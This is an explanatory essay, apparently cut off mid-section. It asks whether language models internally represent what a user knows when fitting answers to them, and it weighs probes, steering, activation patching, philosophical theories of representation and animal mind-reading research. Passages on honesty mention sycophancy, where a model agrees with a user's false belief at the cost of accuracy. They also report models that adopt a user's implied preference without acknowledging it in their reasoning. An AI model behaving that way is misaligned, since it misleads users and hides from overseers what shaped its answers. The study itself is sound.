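# Whether language models must represent a user's knowledge to adjust answers to it

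## What it means to fit an answer to what a user knows

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer the same question in plain words for a beginner and in technical terms for a specialist. It is an open question whether a model needs an internal representation of what the person knows to do this, or whether it can rely on features of the text, such as spelling, vocabulary or a job title, without forming any picture of the reader.

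Suppose a chemistry teacher who has never studied statistics reads that a new catalyst improved a reaction's yield with a p-value of 0.03, and asks a language model what that means. The textbook answer is the informal definition in the American Statistical Association's statement on p-values (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which says that a p-value is the probability, under a given statistical model, of data at least as extreme as those observed. This is correct but of little use to her, since she does not know what "statistical model" or "extreme" mean here.

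A better answer starts from things she does know. RealKM's *Statisticians respond to misuse and misinterpretation of “statistical significance” (p-values) in research* (2016) quotes an interview in which Wasserstein explained p-values with pairs of patients, and the example carries over to chemistry almost unchanged. Suppose she runs the reaction five times with each catalyst, in matched pairs, and the new catalyst gives the higher yield in every pair. If the two were equally good, each pair would be a coin toss, and the new one would win all five with probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.03. That is the p-value, not the probability that the catalysts are equally good. Such an answer explains the statistics with an example from her own subject and does not stop to explain "catalyst" or "yield".

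Her epistemic state on the matter is everything she knows, everything she believes, rightly or wrongly, and everything she has never heard of. She knows about controls and repeat runs. She has probably never met the term "null hypothesis", the assumption (here, that the catalysts are equally good) on which the calculation rests. She may also believe something false, for instance that 0.03 is the chance that the catalyst does nothing. Job titles are a poor guide to whether someone holds such a false belief. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and instructors in research methods, and found misreadings in every group. Whether a person knows one particular fact or concept is item-level knowledge, and it can differ from what their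 general expertise would suggest.

Attempts to fit answers to readers long predate language models. Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, proposed that a computer could quickly model an individual from very little information by assigning the person to a stereotype, accepting that many of the resulting guesses would be uncertain. Paris (1985), in *Description Strategies for Naive and Expert Users*, found that adult and junior encyclopedias use different strategies to describe complex objects, and built those strategies into a program. Some current systems still estimate the user's knowledge in a separate step. *ExPerT* (2026), for example, predicts a user's expertise from wording and typing behaviour and reorganises the explanation to suit. Designers deliberately built the user models in all of these systems. If an ordinary language model has a user model, meaning anything inside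 it that represents attributes of the person it is talking to, training produced it.

### Three ways to produce the teacher's answer

A model could reach a good answer by following surface cues, keeping a rough estimate of the user's level, or representing which items the user knows and does not know.

On the surface-cue account, the model responds to features of her message that go with a lack of statistical training, such as the words "I teach chemistry", the basic question, and the absence of terms like "test statistic". In the model's training text, replies to messages like hers tended to define statistical terms but not chemical ones, so an association between kinds of message and kinds of reply is enough to produce the adjusted answer. The account predicts that the answer should change with the wording even when her knowledge doesn't. For example, if she pastes in a question that a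 statistician friend phrased for her, the reply should shift towards the statistician's level.

On the coarse-estimate account, the model condenses the cues into a rating such as "expert" or "novice", and the rating sets the level of the whole reply. If the model rates this teacher an expert because she has a science degree, the reply leaves "null hypothesis" undefined, and if it rates her a novice, she gets a paragraph on what a catalyst is. If the model instead keeps one rating per subject, high for chemistry and low for statistics, the account predicts exactly the good answer. But separate ratings don't work well when her knowledge is uneven within a subject. If she adds that she works out standard deviations for her titration results every week, a reply based on a low statistics rating still explains standard deviations to her. A reply based on a higher rating omits that explanation,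 but probably also omits the definition of "null hypothesis".

The item-level account predicts that the reply would drop the one explanation, keep the other, and perhaps use the standard deviation as a stepping stone. It also predicts that information about her should persist. Suppose she asks early on, "so there's a 3% chance the catalyst doesn't work?" Under any of the three accounts, the model might give a stock correction, because the misreading is common and the training text presumably contains many corrections of it. A better test is whether the model guards against the mistake ten messages later, when she asks about a different study in words that give no hint of it, as a model that represents her false belief can be expected to do.

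Even a good first reply does little to distinguish the accounts. The variations distinguish them better but still leave some doubt, because a rich enough set of cues can imitate much of what item-level knowledge would do. A model may also mix the methods, for example by using a rating for most users and registering particular items only when someone states them outright.

### From a conversation to the next word

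Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the conversation into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, notes that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, splits "linguistics" into three. The model then turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. Attention lets the list at one position draw on the lists at earlier positions, with weights that decide how much each of them contributes. A second component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the list at each position separately. Both add their results to what was there already, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it (leaving out a rescaling step):

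$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list of numbers after layer $\ell$. These and the other numbers the network computes are its activations. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the conversation and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

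During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token in a vast body of text, and each error leads to a small adjustment of its parameters. The training objective has no term for a user or what she knows. The parameters stay fixed during a conversation, so any information the model has about her in particular must be in the conversation's text and the activations computed from it. In the teacher's case, attention can carry information from "chemistry" and "never studied statistics" to the position where the reply begins, and from there it can raise or lower the probability that the next sentence defines a term.

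Even a surface cue such as a job title can affect the reply only through the model's activations, so finding that activations differ for teachers and for statisticians does not favour any of the three accounts. Telling the accounts apart would require evidence about the form of the difference and how the model uses it.

### Probes, steering and patching

Researchers gather that evidence mainly with three techniques, all of which need access to the network's internals. Outsiders seldom have that access for the strongest commercial models, so most of the experiments use open models of 2 to 70 billion parameters. These are far weaker than the best models of December 2026, and the results may not carry over to stronger models.

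A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of a model's activations. To build one, a researcher would collect conversations with people who do and do not know what a null hypothesis is, record the activations at some layer, and fit the weights to separate the two groups. If the probe also sorts new conversations correctly, the activations contain information about whether the user knows the term.

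A probe may detect a property that the model never uses. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, the standard review of the method, points out that researchers train the probe separately, after the model is finished, so the probe's accuracy cannot show whether the model uses the property to make predictions. He describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues trained a model on examples that all had the same value of some property, so the property was useless for the task. A probe could still learn to predict it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also stresses that activations hold much more than the next-token predictions reveal. A probe's failure is inconclusive too, since the property may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick out.

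A probe sometimes succeeds by learning the task itself rather than by reading what the model represents. A standard check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can only get right by memorising, and see how much better it does on the real ones. This check does not solve a problem specific to users, whose wording tends to reflect their knowledge. A probe for "knows statistics" can score well by detecting the word "regression", whether the model works from cues, ratings or items. Results also depend on where the examples come from. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), probes trained on attributes planted in the prompt were almost perfect on similar prompts but failed on what models inferred from natural conversation.

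Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. The usual recipe takes the average activations for one kind of input, subtracts the average for another, and adds a multiple of the resulting vector $v$ while the model is answering:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. A researcher could subtract the average for self-described experts from the average for self-described novices, add the result while the model answers a statistician, and check whether the reply defines "null hypothesis". If definitions appear reliably, that is evidence that the direction influences behaviour, which a probe alone can't provide. It is weaker evidence about what the direction represents. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention can change several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour by an unintended route. The novice vector might amount to "write simply"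 and represent nothing about anyone's knowledge. If the steered reply also starts explaining unrelated terms such as "catalyst", the vector acts as a general control on difficulty.

Steering also fails outright for some behaviours. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that it works best when the differences between pairs of examples all point roughly the same way, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that it works better the more cleanly the two sets of activations separate. The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a straight direction among the activations. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) find much stronger support for this assumption for some concepts than for all of them. A single direction suits a scale from novice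 to expert better than a record of which of dozens of things one teacher knows, so steering along one vector tests the coarse-estimate account better than the item-level one.

Activation patching is more precise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but replaces a chosen part of the activations with the saved ones. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that part carries information about which landmark the prompt names. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for people outside the field, describes three runs, because the researcher also needs the ordinary output of the second prompt for comparison.

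For the teacher, one prompt could say that she has never studied statistics and the other that she has taught it for years. Patching activations from the beginner's run into the veteran's tests whether they are sufficient to produce the beginner's answer. Patching from the veteran's run into the beginner's tests whether the overwritten activations are necessary for that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different questions. If a model represents her inexperience in two places and either is enough to produce the beginner's answer, overwriting one changes nothing, although both matter. In some models, other components compensate when a researcher disables one, which hides part of its effect.

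Patching results also concern only the difference between the prompts compared. "Never studied" and "taught for years" differ in their words as well as in what they imply about her, so the transplanted activations could represent either difference. A more careful pair would keep the words and swap the people, as in "I have studied statistics but my colleague has not" and "my colleague has studied statistics but I have not". An effect from this pair would be hard to attribute to vocabulary, though it could still come from a coarse rating. The six tests in the next section address how much evidence of this kind would justify saying that a model represents someone's knowledge.

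### Knowledge, opinions and preferences

Experiments on "user models" often fail to distinguish a person's knowledge, opinions, and preferences. The teacher's knowledge is what she does and does not understand about p-values. Her opinions are the positions she takes, for example that the new catalyst is worth the money. Her preferences are what she wants from the reply, such as brevity, no formulas, or encouragement.

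A user's knowledge should change what an answer explains and in what order, but not what it asserts. Her preferences about length or tone can reasonably shape its form. Her opinion of a catalyst, for example, is no reason to report the evidence as stronger than it is. A model could respond to one of these and not another, so a finding that it adapts to preferences doesn't show that it adapts to knowledge. The reasoning that many models now write before they answer doesn't settle which of these influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that all 15 models it tested more often adopted a user's preference without acknowledging it when the preference was implied than when the user stated it.

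False beliefs are difficult to handle because they are both gaps in a user's knowledge and views that the user may be pleased to hear confirmed. If the teacher thinks that 0.03 is the probability that the catalyst does nothing, a model that detects the mistake can correct it or agree with it. Agreeing would be sycophancy, which means shifting an answer towards what the user believes or wants to hear at the cost of accuracy. If sycophancy depends on a representation of her belief, researchers might be able to find that representation and observe how the model uses it. If it depends on a cue such as "I'm fairly sure that", the model may have no such representation, and a remedy aimed at one would not work.

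A true sentence can mislead a particular reader, so fitting an answer to what a user knows is also a matter of honesty. If a model tells the teacher that the improvement was "statistically significant", she may well conclude that it was large. Wasserstein and Lazar list that inference among the errors their statement is meant to prevent, since a tiny effect can produce a small p-value if the sample is big enough. The same sentence would not mislead a statistician. Whether a model can avoid misleading the teacher without some grasp of how she will understand "significant" depends on which of the three accounts is true of that model.

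## What counts as representing someone else's knowledge

Machine-learning researchers often call any intermediate result inside a network a "representation". In that sense, every language model represents the chemistry teacher's knowledge, because her message produces different activations from a statistician's, which leaves nothing to investigate. Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, criticized a similar habit in cognitive science, where the word had come to mean little more than an inner state that makes a causal difference. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, describes a narrower sense, in which a representation is an entity inside a system that stands for something else, often something outside the system, and helps explain how the system manages a task.

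In the teacher's case, the candidate representation is a state of the model's activations that stands for her not knowing what a null hypothesis is. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for an inner state to stand for anything. Psychologists disagree, mostly about chimpanzees and infants, over how to tell whether a creature represents what others know or only tracks what they do. Both disputes matter here because a model could represent a great deal about the teacher's message without representing anything about the teacher.

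### Attributing beliefs because they predict behaviour

On the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account, a system has beliefs if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well, even if no identifiable inner state corresponds to them. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. It involves treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purposes, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of a colleague who agrees to meet at a café in Canberra in three months' time. One can predict where the colleague will be at 10 a.m. that day, which nobody could do in practice by following the physics of their body.

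Suppose we attribute to a language model the belief that the teacher doesn't know the term "null hypothesis", along with the aim of being understood. We would then expect it to define the term on first use, use it freely once she has shown that she follows, and put an introduction to it near the start of any reading list she asks for. If it does this reliably, then on Dennett's account we can say that it believes she doesn't know the term, whether the behaviour comes from a record of items, a rating, or many interacting cues. But if she says she has never studied statistics, later pastes in a question from her statistician friend, and the model drops the definition, the attribution has led us to a wrong prediction.

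A model that defined "null hypothesis" for everybody would be perfectly predictable but would have no belief about this teacher, so being predictable is not enough. Wilder, who applies Dennett's idea to language models, adds that some standard of rationality is unavoidable, because any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and desires. For example, a model's defining the term for a professor of statistics would fit a belief that he has amnesia. Wilder also gives a more exact condition from decision theory. A belief should summarise all the information an agent has about something unknown, so once we fix the belief, the agent's action should no longer depend on the truth. To test this in the teacher example, we would collect conversations in which the model gives the same estimate of how likely the user is to know the term. Within that group, it should define the term equally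 often for users who know it and users who don't. If it defines the term more often for those who don't, the model is using information that the estimate leaves out. Wilder reports that strong models come close to meeting conditions of this kind in simple decision tasks.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model. Researchers can test a person's beliefs by offering a bet, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not care about them. With a model, however, researchers have complete access to the internals and can alter them and start again from the same state, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend examining the internals, though they concede that many theories of belief don't require an inner representation. Their reason is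 practical, and it also applies to the teacher, since replies alone do little to distinguish between the three accounts of adaptation.

### An inner state with a job to do

If we do look inside, a natural starting point is correlation. Smoke carries information about fire because seeing smoke makes fire more likely. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes this exact with mutual information, the amount by which one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

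$$I(Z;R) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid R)$$

Let $Z$ be whether a user knows the term "null hypothesis", $R$ the state of some activations, and $H$ uncertainty in bits. If half of all users know the term, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. If observing $R$ always makes either knowing or not knowing the term 90% likely, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, so $R$ carries about 0.53 bits of information about the user's knowledge.

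Many states meet this requirement. Shea points out that any representation carries information about many conditions at once, and that it often correlates most strongly with its immediate causes. Here, the immediate cause is the text. Activations that correlate with the teacher's ignorance will usually correlate more strongly with her having typed "never studied statistics", so we can't tell from correlation which of the two the state represents.

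The philosopher Fred Dretske added the idea of function. On his theory, as Stich summarises it, an indicator of some condition represents that condition if indicating it is the indicator's function, and learning can supply the function. In the sort of case Dretske had in mind, as Shea describes it, an animal learns to reach to the right after a light comes on because doing so gets it a peanut. The light indicated where the peanut was, which explains why the habit formed, so the inner state that now drives the reach represents the peanut's position. In Dretske's strict sense of "information", as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes, nothing can carry the information that something is so unless it is so, but an indicator can fail to perform its function, and then it misrepresents.

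On Dretske's theory, what a language model's activations represent depends on why training strengthened their link to writing definitions. Perhaps the activations indicated that a reader didn't know a term, which the people who wrote the replies in the training text had also noticed. Or perhaps they indicated only that a message contained certain words that tend to come before definitions in a reply. The two go together in most text, so training history alone doesn't settle which one the activations represent.

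In Ruth Millikan's theory, a state represents the condition under which the response of whatever uses that state succeeds. When a honeybee returns to the hive and dances, the outgoing bees fly in a direction and for a distance that depend on the dance. In Shea's illustration, two seconds of vertical waggling might mean nectar 400 metres away towards the sun, because nectar at that spot made this response succeed in the evolutionary past. In a language model, the later computations that shape the reply use the state. On this view, the state's content is no more specific than its effects. If its only effect is to add a definition of "null hypothesis", it represents that the reader doesn't know the term, because that is when adding the definition works. If it simplifies every sentence, it represents only that the reader is a beginner.

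Shea argues that brains often have no separate part that takes in representations and produces behaviour, so his theory drops the requirement for one. Such a part is also hard to identify in a transformer, because every later layer can draw on what earlier layers have added.

Ramsey's job description challenge is to explain what a state must do to count as a representation. A structure in the body that only absorbs a chemical isn't a pump, even if a biologist calls it one. Similarly, a state that is triggered by the words "I teach chemistry" and in turn triggers definitions is a relay, and nothing in that description makes it a representation of a person. Ramsey argues that structures resembling maps can meet the challenge inside a mechanical system, but mere indicators can't. A "novice" rating that cues push up and down looks like an indicator. A better candidate would mirror how the teacher's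 knowledge is structured, for instance that she understands coin tosses and could get from there to p-values, but can't follow a discussion of statistical power until someone explains the null hypothesis.

### Why the possibility of error matters

Shea holds that any good theory of representation has to account for misrepresentation, because correct representations explain success and incorrect ones explain failure. For example, if a man believes the time is fifteen minutes earlier than it is and reaches the platform nearly fifteen minutes after his train has left, his false belief explains both why he missed it and by how much.

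A language model makes the equivalent mistake when it answers a statistician's hasty, informal question with a lecture on coin tosses. If the model has a state that stands for "this user is new to statistics", the mistake has the same kind of explanation. In that case, the reply should suit a real beginner, and correcting the state should fix the reply.

Yetman requires that a representational state enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. He denies that a criterion for representation needs error. Accuracy and success can occur without each other. A map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly will serve a driver who stays on the highways as well as a perfect map would, while someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably fail.

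His examples do show that a correct map and a successful journey don't always go together. But for claims about a user's mind, the possibility of error also helps us distinguish a state about the user's knowledge from one about the user's words, and robustness can't do that. Suppose the statistician writes "I've never studied statistics" as a joke. If the resulting state represents his words, it is correct, but if it represents his knowledge, it is wrong. Unless a state could be mistaken about the person, there is little reason to say it is about the person at all.

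Egan is more sceptical. She argues that Shea's theory assigns definite contents to states only by appealing to the explainers' purposes, and that content is useful to cognitive scientists but not strictly necessary. If she is right, there may be no deep fact about whether a state means "doesn't know the term" or "would benefit from a definition". The two descriptions can still lead to different predictions. For example, a user who knows the term but is writing a glossary would benefit from a definition, so researchers can test the descriptions by checking what the state does in her conversation.

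### Criteria made for neural networks

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding turned three of these ideas into experimental procedures. Harding counts a pattern of activations as representing a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information in its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property.

If a probe for a property works on new inputs, the model's activations contain information about that property. To show that the model uses this information, a researcher alters the activations so that plausible probes become less certain about the property while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers. The model's performance should then get worse in the expected way. In Harding's example, a model must continue "the man with the children". If it puts 99% on "is" and 1% on "are", removing the information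 about whether the subject is singular should bring them to about 50% each. A switch from "is" to "was" would not be evidence that the model had used that information.

In the teacher's conversation, removing the information about whether she knows "null hypothesis" should leave it uncertain whether the model defines the term, but it shouldn't make the reply chattier or stop it from mentioning catalysts. To test whether the representation can be wrong, one would take a conversation in which the model left the term undefined because her science degree misled it, change the activations to represent that she doesn't know the term, and see whether the model then defines it.

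The hard part is keeping everything else fixed. People who don't know what a null hypothesis is mostly don't know what a confidence interval is either, so activations that carry information about one will carry information about the other. Harding suggests testing on inputs where one property is present without the other, which here means finding or writing conversations with people who know one concept but not the other. Harding also allows that where nobody can separate the properties, it may be indeterminate which one the network represents.

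Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for a state to count as a model's own belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. They drop Harding's condition about misrepresentation as redundant, because anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly. Their earlier tests show how easily a probe can mislead. The probes sorted true from false statements with over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

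A probe for the user's knowledge could fail on negation in the same way. A coherent state would be the same for "I don't know what a null hypothesis is" and "null hypotheses are new to me", and the opposite for "I'm no stranger to null hypotheses". Herrmann and Levinstein also warn that many other properties coincide with truth on any usable dataset, such as being both true and believed by most Westerners. Similarly, "the user knows this" may coincide with "this is common knowledge", so a probe could score very well without carrying any information about the individual user.

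Yetman mainly argues against the claim that language models are look-up tables, which retrieve stored responses and compute nothing. He considers a subtler version in which the model sorts messages into buckets by shared features and retrieves a response that suits the bucket. He replies that this sorting is already a form of representation, since the buckets stand for features of the input. If he is right, even a model that follows surface cues represents the kind of message it has received. He stays neutral on whether language models represent only text or also the world beyond it, and the teacher's case depends on that question.

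### Mind readers and behaviour readers

In 1978 the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind, by which they meant the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a person struggling with a problem, such as bananas out of reach, and then several photographs, one of which showed a solution. She usually picked the solution. Premack and Woodruff suggested that she understood what the person wanted.

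In 2001 Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello let a low-ranking chimpanzee watch someone hide food while a dominant rival either watched too or didn't. The low-ranking chimpanzee went for the food more often when the rival hadn't seen where it was hidden. It may have represented what the rival knew, but the result doesn't prove it.

Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk rejected this inference. The chimpanzee could be following a rule about behaviour, such as going for the food if the rival wasn't facing it when it was placed. A chimpanzee that read minds would rely on the same observable facts about where the rival was looking, so assuming that it also infers what he knows changes no prediction in the experiment. Robert Lurz, in his 2011 book *Mindreading Animals*, calls this the logical problem: any hypothesis that an animal reads minds can be matched by one that it responds directly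 to the cues it would have used to infer mental states.

The argument is, if anything, stronger for language models, because everything a model learns about the teacher reaches it as text. A skeptic can always replace the explanation "the model infers that she doesn't know the term" with "the model responds to the words from which it would have inferred that".

One solution is to use a cue whose meaning the subject has never learned from watching others. Cecilia Heyes proposed such a test in 1998, and Povinelli and Vonk recommended a version of it. A chimpanzee tries on two visors, one see-through and one opaque, that differ only in colour from the outside, and then meets people wearing them. It has never watched anyone behave in either visor, so to treat the wearers differently it would have to draw on its own experience of seeing or not seeing. Lurz objected that the chimpanzee might still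 learn only that one visor blocks a line of gaze, and proposed using situations in which things look different from how they are. In a related experiment that Fumihiro Kano and colleagues reported in 2019, apes first discovered for themselves whether a barrier was see-through or opaque. Their eye movements then anticipated the actions of a person behind it in line with what that person could have seen.

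A researcher can test whether a language model represents a user's knowledge by inventing a cue that no training text connects with any style of reply. Suppose a conversation with a teacher includes a syllabus from her college, which says that a course called Module K covers null hypotheses but not confidence intervals. She later mentions that she passed Module K. If the model then stops defining null hypotheses but still defines confidence intervals, a learned association between wording and reply explains very little of the change. A skeptic can still describe the model as combining sentences, but the combination depends on what the teacher would have learned.

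### One variable in the middle

Andrew Whiten answered the skeptics differently in 1996, in a chapter titled *When Does Smart Behaviour-Reading Become Mind-Reading?* He borrowed an old example about thirst. Rats drink more after going without water, after eating dry food, and after an injection of salt solution. Each of these also makes them press a lever harder for water and tolerate a more bitter taste. A separate rule could link each cause to each effect, but it's simpler to posit one variable, thirst, that all the causes raise and that produces all the effects. Whiten claims that an animal is doing what mind reading amounts to when it combines many different observations of another animal into one inner variable and uses that variable for many different responses. If he is right, skeptics are wrong to demand anything more.

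The teacher's case is similar. The model might learn of her ignorance from her own statement, a basic question, a wrong quiz answer, or a colleague's remark. Her ignorance should affect whether the model defines the term, which example it chooses, whether it warns her against misreading the 0.03, and what it recommends she read. Linking each of these four cues directly to each of the four effects requires sixteen associations, while linking them through an intermediate variable requires only eight.

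The two arrangements also respond differently to intervention. Overwriting a shared variable changes all four effects together, whichever cue set it, whereas sixteen separate links have no single point where an intervention would do this. Researchers can test language models for this difference directly with activation patching, an option Whiten didn't have with animals.

A skeptic can reply that the shared variable might represent a kind of behaviour, such as "writes like a beginner", rather than what the user knows. Whiten's test doesn't rule this out, since an ordinary novice-to-expert rating easily passes it by combining dozens of cues and affecting the whole reply.

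### Tracking minds cheaply

Heyes has since argued that much apparent mind reading in people is what she calls submentalizing, in which general processes such as attention and memory produce the same effects without any thought about minds. In one well-known task, adults count the dots on the walls of a pictured room, and they are slower when a figure in the room faces only some of the dots. Many psychologists took this to show that people automatically register what the figure sees. Heyes and her colleagues replaced the figure with an arrow and found a similar slowdown, so the figure may simply have been directing people's attention.

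The comparable process in a language model is following surface cues, such as answering a plainly worded message in plain words. The arrow experiment kept the supposed cause of the effect and removed the mind. A similar test could keep the plain wording but change what the user knows, by giving the model a plainly worded question from someone it has good reason to think is an expert.

*How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2013) describes an ability between submentalizing and a full theory of mind. A minimal mind reader tracks a simpler relation called registration, rather than representing beliefs as such. A person registers an object at the place where they last encountered it, and will act as if it were still there. Tracking registration is enough to predict that someone will look in the wrong box for a toy that has moved. It is not enough when the way a person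 thinks of an object matters, for example when they don't realise that two descriptions fit the same thing.

A minimal user model for the teacher would be a list of the things she has met, including "catalyst", "yield" and "standard deviation" but not "null hypothesis". That would be enough to produce the definition she needs, but it would go wrong where she knows something under another description. She may well understand the assumption that two catalysts are equally good, and reason with it correctly, without knowing that statisticians call it the null hypothesis. A list can only count the null hypothesis as known or unknown, so it can't record what a good explanation would tell her, that she already has the idea and lacks only the name.

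Jonathan Phillips and colleagues, in *Knowledge Before Belief* (2021), argue that representing what others know is more basic than representing what they believe. They draw on studies of non-human primates, of young children and of how quickly adults make such judgements. Because only truths can be known, one can represent what someone knows without representing a false view of the world. But one must allow that each may know things the other doesn't. For example, the teacher knows which catalyst she used last week and the model doesn't, while the model knows what a null hypothesis is and she doesn't.

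Her false belief about the 0.03 requires more than either. The model has to have available both what the figure means and what she thinks it means. Dennett and two other philosophers made a related point in their responses to Premack and Woodruff. They argued that the convincing case is one where the other's belief is false, because an observer who relies only on its own view of the facts will then predict the wrong action.

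### The six tests

These arguments yield six conditions on a state inside a language model.

1. The state carries information about what the person knows, including for new people and new wordings.
2. The model uses the state in producing its answer, so that altering it, with other things held fixed, changes the answer in the way its supposed content predicts.
3. The state can be wrong about the person, and when it is, the error explains what is wrong with the answer.
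4. Many different cues feed the one state, and it has many different effects.
5. The state is separate from the model's own view of the facts, so that the model can register that the teacher believes something false, or that she lacks a term it uses correctly.
6. The state is specific to the item known, so that "null hypothesis" can change while "standard deviation" stays where it is.

All six are matters of degree. The fourth and sixth are hard to meet together in practice. A general rating does very well on the fourth and fails the sixth, while a detector for the sentence "I don't know what a null hypothesis is" can look specific but have only one cue and one effect. A state that passed both would be specific to the null hypothesis and would still respond both to a failed quiz and to a plain admission.

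No account requires everything on the list. The table shows what each one requires and whether a coarse estimate of expertise would be enough.

| Account | Tests it requires | Would a coarse expertise estimate do? |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | None directly, since behaviour must fit the attributed belief | Yes, where it predicts replies as well as a finer attribution |
| Dretske | 1, 2 and 3 | Yes, if training kept the state because it indicated expertise |
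| Millikan | 2 and 3 | Yes, if its effects suit beginners in general |
| Ramsey | 2, with content that matters to the state's job | Doubtful, since a rating looks like a mere indicator |
| Shea | 2 and 3, with 1 or a map-like correspondence | Yes |
| Harding | 1, 2 and 3 | Yes |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | 1 and 2, which bring 3 with them, and coherence across phrasings | Hardly, since it can't register "knows this but not that" |
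| Yetman | 1 and 2, and the many effects in 4 | Yes |
| Whiten | 4, which takes in 1 and 2 | Yes |
| Butterfill and Apperly | 5 and 6, for a simple relation to particular things | No |
| Phillips and colleagues | 5 and 6, for knowledge but not false belief | No |

Most general theories of representation rightly accept the coarse estimate of someone's expertise. How expert a person is in statistics is a fact that an inner state can stand for and that a model can get wrong. The accounts that reject the estimate are mostly about tracking another mind, which requires representing whether a particular person has learned a particular thing. A model that passed the first four tests with a rating of the teacher's expertise would therefore represent her level, and might write to her very well, but it would have no state that stood for her belief about the 0.03.

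## Fitting an answer by surface cues alone

A model could fail all six tests and still write the chemistry teacher a good reply. Anyone who claims to have found a user model inside a network therefore has to rule out the strongest version of the surface-cue account, in which several routes work together.

### From the message to the reply

The simplest way for a model to fit its answer to a user is to match the vocabulary, spelling, sentence length and formality of the question. People do something similar. As Ostrand and Ferreira (2019) note, speakers tend to reuse the sentence structures their partner has just used, which they can do without considering what the partner knows. In a language model, specialist words in the question make specialist words in the reply more likely. Once the first sentence of the reply is technical, it becomes part of the text the model is continuing and makes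 the next sentence more likely to be technical too.

Matching an answer to the style of the user's message fails when the message contains pasted text. Suppose the teacher copies a paragraph from the methods section of the catalyst paper and adds "what does this mean?" Almost every word in her message comes from the paper, so the reply is in the paper's style, although she has just indicated that she can't follow it. The opposite error occurs when a statistician types in a hurry, or in a third language, and gets an answer that is too basic.

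A model can also continue the way forum replies usually continue after a question of that kind. This can work well because the people who wrote the replies thought about their readers. Somebody who answered "what does p = 0.03 mean, I never took stats" had already worked out that the asker wouldn't know the term "null hypothesis". A model that reproduces the pattern benefits from that reasoning without repeating it, and its answer may include the coin-toss example and the usual correction. The method fails when the asker is unlike most people who ask the question. If those are mainly students on a statistics course, the usual reply may rely on earlier chapters of a course the teacher never took. A retired statistician who asks the same question to check the wording of a museum label also gets the students' reply.

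Self-labels are also surface cues. When someone writes "as a nurse", the reply uses the vocabulary that goes with nursing in the training text, so "contraindicated" appears without a definition. The label guides many word choices, often correctly. But a school nurse and an intensive-care nurse use the same label, and "I teach chemistry" covers only half of the teacher's question. Even "statistician" doesn't guarantee statistical understanding, since Lytsy and colleagues found that some statisticians misread p-values. A label also describes the writer, who isn't always the reader. If a nurse asks how to explain a biopsy result to her father, the advice should suit her and the suggested wording should suit him. A model that uses the label to set the level of the whole answer will give her wording that he can't follow.

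The surface rule most easily mistaken for real knowledge of the user is to treat every term she has already used as known. If the teacher has written "standard deviation" but not "null hypothesis", she gets exactly the reply that the item-level account predicts, though the model needs only attention to earlier occurrences of a word. The rule fails when she asks "what on earth is a null hypothesis?", because the question contains the term, but skipping terms inside questions would fix that. That kind of fix doesn't help when a user misunderstands a term she uses fluently. If the teacher writes "the p-value is 0.03, so there's a 3% chance the catalyst does nothing", the rule counts "p-value" as known, and the model continues its explanation using a word that she understands differently. The rule also fails for a statistician who asks a short question in plain words, because she has used no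 technical terms and so gets every one defined.

Finally, a model could explain everything to everybody. This takes no information about the user, so it isn't adaptation, but it would pass for adaptation in any evaluation that tested only beginners. A specialist has to search through the explanations for the answer, and the teacher has to read what a yield is. The explanations also have no natural stopping point. A definition of the null hypothesis is likely to mention a population or a distribution, and those need definitions too unless the reader already knows them. A designer can set the stopping point at, say, what people learn in secondary school, but that fits an average reader rather than the particular person asking.

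Training presumably blends these routes and adds exceptions, such as giving less weight to words inside quotation marks. A blend makes fewer mistakes than any single route, and each exception limits the remaining mistakes to rarer cases. Ordinary conversations are therefore poor evidence against the view that a model relies on such a blend.

### How much speakers model their listeners

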